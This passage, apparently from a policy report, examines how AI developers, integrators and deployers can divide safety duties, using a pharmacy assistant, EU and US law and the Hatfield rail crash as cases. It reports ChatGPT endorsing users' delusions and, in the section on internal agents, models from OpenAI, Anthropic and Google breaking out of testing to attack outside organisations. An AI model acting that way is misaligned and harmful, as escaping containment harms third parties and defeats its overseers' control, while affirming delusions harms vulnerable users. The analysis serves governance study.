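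### Keeping both roles in one firm

Many of these difficulties arise at the boundaries between companies, so a developer might avoid them by building and running the product itself. The same company would then see users' conversations and be able to change the model's weights, and its departments could warn each other without a contract.

We can partly test this idea with ChatGPT, because OpenAI both trains the models and runs the service. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users and 20 billion messages a week, that comes to about 630,000 people and 2 million messages. Many of these people would have had symptoms anyway, so the figures don't measure how many ChatGPT made ill. Hilbert also cites more direct evidence of a fault in the product. Among users who endorsed delusions in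 15 per cent of their messages, ChatGPT did so in 30 per cent of its replies.

As a single firm, OpenAI could estimate how common these signs were across its whole service, which no pharmacy chain could do for a model it reaches through a supplier. But ChatGPT still agreed with people's delusions, even though one company held the messages, the instructions and the weights. The failure can't be explained by another firm withholding a test result. Hilbert's figures show that combining the roles in one firm is not enough to prevent this kind of harm. They don't show what went wrong inside OpenAI, and because there are no matching figures for products divided among several firms, they can't show whether combining the roles makes such harm more or less likely.

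A product that looks like one firm's work may contain another firm's technology. After a 14-year-old boy's suicide, his family sued Character Technologies, whose companion chatbot he had been using. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

The derailment at Grayrigg followed a missed inspection that Network Rail had both planned and staffed. A developer that runs its own product likewise needs a list of tasks, assigning each to a team rather than a company. It also loses the outside customer who might have asked difficult questions before launch. And a developer can't take over every duty, because it has no pharmacists in each branch.

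### Who may restrict how a model is used

The American military's use of Anthropic's model Claude shows how little a developer may know about what deployers do with its model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026), the military used Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, in its campaign against Iran. The platform uses Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and help match weapons to them. In the terms used for the pharmacy, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the integrator and US Central Command the deployer.

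On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, and that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies because "a human makes the final decision". As The Next Web pointed out, those statements are hard to reconcile. A company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether a human properly reviewed the result. It is not known whether Claude played any part in choosing that target. Amnesty International USA said in June that the Pentagon had not released its investigation, and the findings were still unpublished in late November.

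Anthropic could reasonably require that a human decide, but only the military could check whether people were meeting that condition, perhaps with records from Palantir's platform. The human review also has to be more than a formality. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have been reviewing targets at the same time, so the figure does not show that any review was hasty, but it does explain why Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

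Anthropic and the Pentagon were by then in court over whether a developer may restrict military use at all. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government rejected any restrictions (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*) and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

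The Pentagon's case is mainly about authority. It holds that elected officials and military commanders answer for military operations, and that they cannot plan those operations if a supplier might withhold a tool it has already sold them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses that Anthropic had excluded. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

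Anthropic argues first from its knowledge of Claude, which it says is not ready for safe use in either of the excluded areas, according to a California judge's order published as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and its lawyer argued that a government that disliked them could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also said that once Claude was running on classified systems, it could not see how the military used the model or switch it off.

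Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users had requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges held that balancing the competing risks was a matter for the President and the Secretary of War. They also accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government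 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The judges disagreed about what the supply-chain law covers. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority looked at what Anthropic does and treated its motives as irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but the dissent raises a serious concern for any supplier that attaches safety conditions to its product. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic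 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeal ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, but it does not oblige Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions or settle whether the restrictions were wise. It is also consistent with Anthropic's point about classified systems. A developer can shape what a model will refuse before handing it over and still be unable to observe it afterwards.

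Separating the duties makes much of the disagreement easier to handle. The developer is the right firm to say what its model can't do reliably, and the deployer is the right one to run its operations and check that people follow its rules. But the four questions don't help decide whether a developer may refuse a use that the deployer considers lawful and necessary, because that is a dispute about authority. The pharmacy chain could face a mild version of this dispute if the developer's terms forbid advice on children's doses, which the chain regards as an ordinary part of pharmacy. The chain can't declare its supplier a security risk, so it needs to find out about the restriction before it signs the contract.

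### A duty table for the pharmacy

The table below applies the four questions to the medicines assistant, in the case where a single software firm accesses the model through an API.

| Task | Accountable firm | Why this firm | What the others owe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and correct faults in the model, such as confusing drug names | Developer | Only it can change the weights, and one repair reaches every product | The software firm sends examples of failures |
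| Test the complete assistant before launch | Software firm | It chose the instructions and tools, and can change them | The developer supplies known weaknesses; the chain supplies realistic questions and pharmacists to judge the answers |
| Decide who may use the assistant and what the app promises | Pharmacy chain | It knows its customers and writes the app's text | Both suppliers state which uses they have tested and which they forbid |
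| Update the assistant after a new drug warning | Software firm | It can edit the instructions and the database | The chain forwards the warning the same day and approves the new answer |
| Have pharmacists review risky answers | Pharmacy chain | It employs the pharmacists and sets their workload | The software firm transfers the conversation with its full text |
| Retest the assistant when the model changes | Software firm | It holds the earlier tests and can compare results | The developer gives notice and keeps the old version available meanwhile |
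| Watch live conversations for errors | Software firm | It has the fullest record of what the assistant did | The chain sends complaints and pharmacists' corrections; the developer passes on faults found elsewhere |
| Switch the assistant off | Pharmacy chain | It can judge the harm to patients and offer them a pharmacist instead | The software firm builds a switch that the chain can use alone; both suppliers report serious faults at once |
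| Keep this list complete | Software firm | It deals with both of the other firms | Each firm reports any task that it finds without an owner |

The software firm carries five of the nine tasks because it sits between the other two firms and can change the assistant cheaply. It may also be the smallest of the three. If it has nobody who can judge medical answers, the chain should pay for that work or choose another supplier. Moving a task to another firm helps only if that firm can do it better. If the model is open-weight, the software firm might also have to correct the model.

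### Signs of a bad division

A task with no owner is hard to spot, because nobody is waiting for the work and so nobody complains when it isn't done. One way to find such tasks is to give each firm a blank copy of the table and ask it to fill in the second column without consulting the others. Any task that all three firms assign to someone else has no owner. Tracking new drug warnings is a likely example, since the chain may assume that the software firm does it, while the software firm assumes that the chain's pharmacists do.

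The same exercise also identifies tasks with two owners. A second check is often worth having, but if the developer and the software firm both think they are in charge of testing drug names, each may do less because the other is doing it. The record should name the firm responsible for the result and describe the other firm's work as an extra check. Similarly, the developer and the software firm can both switch off the assistant in an emergency, but only the chain has the duty to decide when patients' safety requires it.

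An owner that cannot act is easy to overlook because the table still looks complete. Railtrack, for example, was responsible for overseeing its contractors but was unable to do so. Whoever checks the division can find such cases by asking, for each row, what the owner would do if the problem appeared tomorrow morning. If a pharmacist reports that the assistant is doubling a dose, and the chain has to email the software firm and wait for a reply before it can switch the assistant off, the chain cannot yet carry out its duty. The same is true of a pharmacist who has to review 400 flagged answers in an afternoon.

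These failures may come from bargaining as much as from oversight. A large developer can write terms that pass a task to its customers, and a large chain can do the same to a small software firm. When a task has gone to the firm with the least power to refuse it, the four questions are worth asking again.

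## How current laws divide the duties

Firms can divide many of these tasks by contract, but a statute may already assign some of them to one firm. The most detailed such statute is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk AI would have started to apply. It postponed those rules and rewrote part of Article 25, which covers cases where one firm takes over or alters another firm's system. Guides written before the amendment are likely to be wrong about both the start date and Article 25.

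### Duties of developers, integrators and deployers

Under the EU AI Act, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the integrator is usually the provider of an AI system. The heaviest duties on integrators and deployers apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

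The dates in this table come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Role | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (developer) | Document the model for authorities and integrators. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, but 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
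| Provider of any system that talks to people (usually the integrator) | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system (usually the integrator) | Manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records, have the system assessed before sale and monitor it afterwards | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
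| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep its logs, and stop using it if it may be dangerous | The same two dates |

A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that can spread through the products built on a highly capable model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

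Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. These duties match the duty table for the pharmacy. An overloaded pharmacist would lack the necessary support.

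The provider's duty to manage risks covers only those it can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. It can't reduce a shortage of pharmacists at one branch in either way, so that risk falls to the deployer. But the Act requires a separate impact assessment only from certain deployers, mainly public bodies and firms that provide public services, lend money or sell insurance, and only for Annex III uses. Other deployers could meet their duties without writing down what might go wrong on their own premises.

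Older products may be exempt for longer than the table suggests. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, they will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Two identical assistants could therefore come with different legal duties because one went on sale a month earlier.

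### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 gives the provider's duties to another firm in three situations, listed in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page:

1. The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

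Any deployer, importer, distributor or other third party can become a provider in these ways. For example, a retailer that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants would become a provider by changing the assistant's purpose, perhaps without anyone in the personnel department realising it. The retailer would then have all of a provider's duties, including assessment before use, for a product it did not build.

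The Act allows a contract to allocate the duties differently when a firm rebrands a system, but has no such provision for a firm that modifies the system or changes its purpose. A supplier's promise to "handle compliance" would therefore give the retailer little protection against a regulator, though it might help the retailer recover its costs.

### What the first supplier must hand over

Once the duties have moved, the original provider is no longer the legal provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate closely with the new one. The original Act described this help only in general terms, as "necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access". The 2026 amendment says that, where relevant, it includes:

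- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the provider's duties;
- the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The new list is clearly better for firms further down the supply chain. A supplier that knows its assistant confuses similar drug names can no longer argue that this flaw was not "necessary information".

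The original provider can avoid the handover by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption has a fair basis, since the maker of an office assistant can't prepare to support everyone who might use it for medicine or recruitment. But a firm that ignores the warning takes on every duty of a provider and has no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to perform them. The exemption therefore protects the public only if the warning stops people from making the change.

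A single line in the terms of service may not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission expects a provider to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms. If those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, a disclaimer alone does not help. The guidelines cover classification, not the handover, but a provider that promotes medical use in its brochure would also struggle to show that it had clearly ruled that use out.

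These handover rules apply to whoever first supplied an AI system. A developer that supplies only a model comes under a different paragraph of Article 25. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model, tool or component in it must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Firms that publish free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so a developer that gives away such a model's weights still needs an agreement.

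Both firms have a duty to make this agreement, which gives a small integrator an argument when a large developer offers only its standard terms. The law doesn't specify how much access is enough, beyond a reference to the state of the art. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, may publish voluntary contract terms, which could give the smaller firm a starting point that its supplier did not write.

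### The pharmacy assistant under the EU rules

Suppose the pharmacy chain has branches in Ireland as well as Britain, so the Act applies to the assistant there. The assistant may or may not be high-risk, because it does not clearly fit any use in Annex III. The nearest entries cover access to public healthcare, the pricing of health insurance, and emergency calls and triage. Transferring a customer with chest pain to a pharmacist is a small part of what the assistant does, but a version that decided who needed an ambulance would be much closer to emergency triage.

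The more likely route is through medical device law. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The court was interpreting an older directive, and the software was for prescribers, but its function is very similar to checking a customer's dispensing record. Under the current Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs approval from an outside body. An assistant that checks a customer's own medicines would then be high-risk under Annex I. An assistant that only repeated general information from leaflets probably would not be a medical device.

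The assistant in our example advises customers about their own medicines, so the firms would be unwise to assume it is outside the rules. Its classification depends heavily on its intended purpose, which the Act defines using sales materials as well as technical documents. The chain's marketing staff could therefore affect the classification by promising "personal advice".

If the assistant is high-risk, the firms' duties under Articles 25 and 26 start on 2 August 2028. The software firm would normally be the provider, and the chain would be the deployer. The developer already has to give integrators documentation, and it would also have to make a written agreement with the software firm.

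Branding could change this, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a firm that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the chain commissions the assistant and brands it as its own pharmacist's helper, the chain may be the provider from the first day, even without Article 25. If it puts its name on a high-risk assistant that the software firm already sells, Article 25 leads to much the same result, subject to their contract. A chain that does not want the provider's duties should decide, before it designs the app, whose name customers will see.

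If the assistant is not high-risk, Articles 25 and 26 do not apply to it. The developer still has to document the model, and customers must know that they are talking to AI. The Act would not require pharmacists to review answers or the software firm to explain known failures to the chain, though medical, consumer and data-protection law might require some of this. The three firms would have to write most of the duties in the table into their contracts.

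Even with a firm classification, the details of the duties might soon change. Lawmakers have given the Commission until August 2027 to specify where product laws, such as the one on medical devices, already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the overlapping AI duties.

### Laws in the United States and South Korea

| Law | Who has duties | What it mainly covers | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
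| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risks | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risks | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Developers and deployers | Important decisions about people, such as jobs, housing and health care | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers and businesses that offer products or services using their AI | High-impact uses, generative AI and the largest models | 22 January 2026 |

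California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if its annual revenue is above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53.

Neither law imposes any duty on the pharmacy chain or the software firm, and neither would require the developer to correct a confusion between drug names. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Wrong advice that harms customers one at a time is outside that definition, however many it harms.

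Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new law requires developers to give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses and limits. Deployers must disclose when they use the system, explain unfavorable decisions to the people affected, and offer them a human review. The medicines assistant gives advice but does not decide whether anyone receives health care, so it is probably also outside the Colorado law. Because the state has changed its rules twice, firms should work from the current text rather than a summary.

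South Korea's law comes closest to covering every company involved in the pharmacy chain's AI service. It treats health care as a possible high-impact area. A business that builds a service on another company's AI has duties that include risk management, human oversight and telling users about the AI. The software firm would have these duties, and the pharmacy chain might too, because it offers the service to the public. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

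The American laws on the largest models suit dangers that only a few developers can control, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon. They don't cover the ordinary failures that depend on an integrator's instructions or a deployer's staff. A firm can comply with SB 53 without agreeing with its customers on which tests each of them will run.

The federal government also opposes the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order could not repeal any state law by itself. Before relying on one of these laws, a firm should check whether Congress or a court has since blocked it.

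### The railway duty to cooperate

Article 4 of the EU's railway safety law, Directive 2016/798, makes infrastructure managers and train operators each responsible for the safety of their own part of the railway. Both must control the risks they create, cooperating where appropriate, and allow for risks from other firms' activities. Manufacturers, maintenance firms and other suppliers must also control risks, and make sure that what they supply meets the stated requirements and conditions of use. Any of these firms that learns of a dangerous defect must take any corrective action it can and tell the others involved.

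Britain has a similar duty in its Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006. Regulation 22 requires the firms on a railway to cooperate so that it runs safely. Train operators also need a safety certificate, and infrastructure managers need a safety authorisation. The Office of Rail and Road issues both, so the track owner no longer approves its customers' safety cases, which Railtrack did in its early years.

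Under these rules, the track owner and the train operator must each consider how the other's work affects its own part, so the question of greasing should come up. Neither could answer it by saying that greasing was the other's job, although the rules do not specify which of them buys the grease.

The AI Act contains pieces of this arrangement. Original providers must help new ones, model suppliers must make written agreements, and deployers must report dangers to providers. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the original provider can opt out of its part. The Act does not generally require the developer, integrator and deployer to look together for dangers that arise from how their work combines. In the example of medicines bought abroad, each firm could comply with the Act without any one person learning all three facts.

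A general duty to cooperate would be harder to apply to AI, because a developer cannot work with every deployer the way a track owner works with train operators. The developer could reasonably owe the duty to integrators, who would owe it to deployers. Railway firms can also lose the certificate or authorisation they need to operate, while the Act has no equivalent licence for deployers. Evans's accident figures cannot isolate the duty's effect on railway safety, so the argument for copying it relies on tasks such as greasing, not on measured results.

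### Developers' tests and internal agents

Most of the Act's duties begin when a firm places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. A developer testing its own agent has no integrator or deployer to share the work with, and it is disputed whether the Act applies to such testing at all.

The dispute became urgent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

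The AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and then asked both companies for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales.

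The companies' best defence is the wording of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before a firm places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A separate exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

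The exclusion for testing does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into another company fits that definition poorly, so the exclusion may still apply.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Mentioning development would be odd if nothing before release could count. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The counterargument is that Article 55 applies to general-purpose models, whose definition excludes a model still under research.

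Under this wording, a developer has a strong case if the model was new, unreleased and only being tested. Its case is weaker if the agent ran on a model version the developer had already released, because the testing exclusion covers only the period before release. An investigator would need to know which version was running and when the developer first supplied it to anyone.

Developers often give staff a new model months before releasing it to the public, and may use it to write code, review security or help build the next model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such everyday internal use. One argument for coverage is that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the firm's own use in the EU. Another is that an agent that handles personnel or legal work is hard to describe as existing solely for scientific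 research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

Part of this argument could fail if the agent is used outside the EU. A developer whose staff use an agent only in California is not putting it into service for its own use in the EU. The Act can also cover foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but it is less clear how that rule would apply to an agent whose work stays inside the company.

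California's SB 53 is clearer on internal use. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, even before release. It doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a test agent stealing one company's passwords. A developer can address these by applying its own duty table to tests and internal agents, naming who approves internet access, who watches the agent and who can stop it.

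## Finding hazards that arise between firms

A duty table covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Interface hazards are easy to leave out because each firm's own part may look sound. The 2000 Hatfield derailment involved two such hazards. The interaction between trains and track cracked the rails in a way that neither side's standards prevented, and one badly cracked rail stayed in use while several companies arranged to replace it.

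### The Hatfield derailment

At 12:10 on 17 October 2000, an express train left King's Cross in London for Leeds. Thirteen minutes later it was rounding a curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield, at about 115 mph when the outer rail broke up beneath it. The locomotive and first two coaches stayed on the track, but the rest of the train derailed. The buffet car hit two structures supporting the overhead wires, and four people in it died. More than 70 others were hurt. One 35-metre length of rail had broken into over 300 pieces, according to Adrian Gray's history of the line, quoted in North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023).

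The prosecution at the later trial said that the fault in this rail had been known for 21 months. In early 2000, after a worrying case in Durham, Railtrack's engineers reviewed the whole line for similar cracking and ranked the Welham Green curve among the most urgent sites. They planned to replace its rails in May, then moved the work forward to April. The new rails arrived on 28 April and lay beside the cracked one for nearly six months. A job at Hatfield overran, and the work at Welham Green was delayed, with people eventually suggesting dates in early 2001.

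Several firms had to agree before anyone could fit the replacement rails. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* explains that one contractor had found the fault and another had won the replacement work. The second contractor then had to negotiate with Railtrack over when it could get access to the track. Railtrack paid penalties when trains ran late, which gave it a reason to put off closing the line and to avoid slowing the trains.

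Yet slowing the trains was the obvious precaution until the new rails were installed. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) gives the direct cause as a train travelling at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as being in poor condition. Somebody should have replaced the rail or imposed a speed restriction. The report recommends that Railtrack specify who is responsible for imposing such restrictions.

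### How wheels and track cracked the rail

Engineers call this kind of damage rolling contact fatigue. Each passing train wheel presses and drags on an area of rail about the size of a five pence coin. After enough wheels have passed, short cracks form at the surface and grow at a shallow angle. Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack?*, written by four engineers who studied the problem after the crash, reports that the cracks tend to turn downwards when they reach about 30 millimetres, and the rail then becomes much more likely to break.

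Kemp explains that cracks grow faster in the later stage because the outside of a new rail cools before the core, which leaves the outer layer squeezed and the core stretched. A crack therefore grows slowly through the outer layer and then quickly through the core. Ordinary wear counteracts cracking by removing the top layer of metal before cracks can grow, and maintenance firms can do the same deliberately by grinding the rail.

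Kemp traces how separate decisions about trains and track, usually made for good reasons, unintentionally led rails to crack by adding to the stress on them or to the need for maintenance.

| Decision | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller wheels on passenger trains | Lower floors and easier wheelchair access | A smaller contact patch, so higher pressure |
| Swapping worn left and right rails instead of buying new ones | Cheaper track | A poor fit between wheel and rail, so trains needed heavily damped suspension |
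| Stiffer suspension | Stability at high speed | Axles couldn't line up with the curve, so wheels dragged harder along the rail |
| One powerful locomotive instead of one at each end | Lower cost, and a safety ruling on power cables between vehicles | 190 kilonewtons of pull from a single vehicle, where the older train had 80 from each of two |
| Heavier coaches | Crash protection and air conditioning | More weight on each wheel |
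| Low maintenance budgets | Limits on public spending and an unrealistic plan for Railtrack's finances | Less rail grinding and replacement than the track needed |

The suspension figures suggest that some of this stress was avoidable. According to Ingenia, the stiffness needed for stability generally rises with the square of a train's speed. The coaches in the Hatfield train were designed for 140 mph and the previous type for 125 mph, so higher speed alone would justify about 25 per cent more stiffness. By Kemp's figures, the newer coaches were 2.4 times as stiff. Other things affect stability, including how well the wheels fit the rails, but the engineers in Ingenia also suspected that many British trains were much stiffer than they needed to be.

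They also found that rails could crack in this way even when the track and the trains were both well within the industry's safety standards. A track owner and a train operator could each have passed an audit while their equipment was damaging the rail. This matters for dividing safety duties because checking each firm against its own standard would not have found the problem.

### What Balfour Beatty and Railtrack failed to do

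Balfour Beatty, the maintenance contractor, was supposed to find damaged rails through several layers of inspection. The barrister Tony Bingham described what went wrong in a column for Building. Staff walked the line every week looking for a list of defects, and one inspector admitted that what he was doing was useless. A section manager was meant to inspect the line every eight weeks, but he let the gap grow to five and a half months and forged a record of one inspection. A track engineer, whose checks were due every two years, made one two months before the crash.

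Working conditions were also poor. Gray writes that staff standing on the track at Welham Green would see an approaching express only four seconds before it reached them. A train at 115 mph covers about 200 metres in that time. Staff therefore often inspected the track from the side of the line, where fine surface cracks are harder to see.

Contractors also tested rails with ultrasound, which can find flaws inside the metal. According to the safety regulator's interim report, quoted by BreakingNews.ie, these methods did not seem to have been designed for this kind of fatigue crack. According to Bingham, the results still pointed to danger, but the people who received them hadn't been trained to recognise it.

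Railtrack had not made sure that its rails were ground regularly or that this one was replaced before it failed. The Court of Appeal named both omissions, Forlin reports in *Death at work*. Railtrack was also badly placed to supervise its contractor. According to Kemp, the manager responsible for quality standards in the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". Another Railtrack manager said that discussions of track work at Hitchin, where the Balfour Beatty team was based, were too technical for him to follow.

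When British Rail broke up, its research did not reliably reach the managers who had to decide whether a rail was safe. Its research centre had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s, and a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's specification was not enough to guard against it. Yet days after the crash the regulator still described the cracking as "yet to be fully understood", according to The Independent's *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*. Fred Mau, writing to Railway Gazette, called the breakage foreseeable and complained of a "shallowness of knowledge" in the industry.

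In 2005 Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to breaking health and safety law, and a jury convicted Network Rail, as Railtrack's successor. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against individual managers. He fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million, but the Court of Appeal cut Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million because it thought the gap between the two fines was too wide.

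### Was anyone responsible for the whole?

The official inquiry blamed Balfour Beatty's maintenance and Railtrack's supervision of it. Kemp thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the inquiry's 250-page final report had almost nothing on how the railway had reached the point where ordinary trains cracked ordinary track. He puts much of the blame on the way ministers divided the industry. Engineers from both sides could no longer meet to agree on the least bad compromise, and nobody was accountable for the result.

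The Engineer reported that Balfour Beatty also blamed a systemic failure of the whole industry, but the company had just been fined and had an obvious reason to take that view. Kemp has an interest too, because he used to work for the company that built the locomotive, but he lists the locomotive's powerful pull as one of the causes.

The official finding better explains why this rail broke under a train at full speed. Engineers knew it was faulty and had new rails on site, so a speed restriction could have protected passengers whatever had caused the cracks. Kemp's argument better explains why cracks were so common. According to Railway Gazette, Railtrack found them after the crash in rails of various steels and ages, some less than 12 months in service, so one contractor's bad inspections could not have caused such widespread cracking.

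In 2002 the investigators recommended that Railtrack and the train operators review the design of track and trains together, but treated design as secondary to the failures of management.

Kemp's own evidence also limits how much we can blame the split. He writes that British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well, and that it never included preventing this kind of fatigue in its specifications for new trains. British Rail itself ordered the Hatfield locomotive. The firms bidding to build it faced a two-year deadline and stiff penalties, so they had little reason to work on a difficult problem that the customer hadn't mentioned. British Rail had researchers who knew about the danger and a chairman accountable for the whole railway, but it still didn't ask its suppliers to address the problem.

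The number of broken rails has since fallen from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22, according to Hazell. Better cooperation between track and train engineers may have contributed, but Network Rail also replaced and ground far more rail, with much more public money. The gaps between firms have not closed either, and the rail regulator, ORR, still refers to "longstanding weaknesses at organisational interfaces" in its report for 2025–26.

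### How firms can look for hazards together

Two existing methods can be combined to look for interface hazards. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, so it can find dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. The EU's common safety method for railway risk assessment (Regulation 402/2013) has useful rules about who must deal with each hazard. It applies when a railway firm plans a change significant enough to affect safety.

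Neither method was written for three companies sharing a chatbot, so the procedure below is an adaptation.

1. Agree which harms to prevent. For the medicines assistant these might be a customer taking a dangerous combination of drugs, and a customer with an emergency not getting help.
2. Draw every person, firm and program that affects those harms. Use one kind of arrow for control, such as an instruction or a command to switch off, and another for information, such as a test result or complaint.
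3. For each arrow, ask what would happen if the instruction or signal were missing, wrong or late, and what could cause that.
4. Assign each hazard to one firm, with a safeguard, a date and a way to check that the safeguard works.

At Hatfield, no one ordered the trains to slow down, an inspection record was wrong, and the rail replacement was late. The third step might identify similar failures at the pharmacy, among others.

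| Instruction or signal | Missing | Wrong | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name, from the model to the interaction database | The model answers from memory and never looks the drug up | It looks up a similar name and finds no interaction | The result arrives after the assistant has replied |
| Request for help, from the assistant to a pharmacist | A customer writes "tight chest" and the assistant carries on | The assistant sends so many trivial cases that pharmacists skim them | The customer waits 40 minutes |
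| New drug warning, from the chain to the software firm | Nobody forwards it | Someone forwards the warning for a different drug | It sits in an inbox over the weekend |
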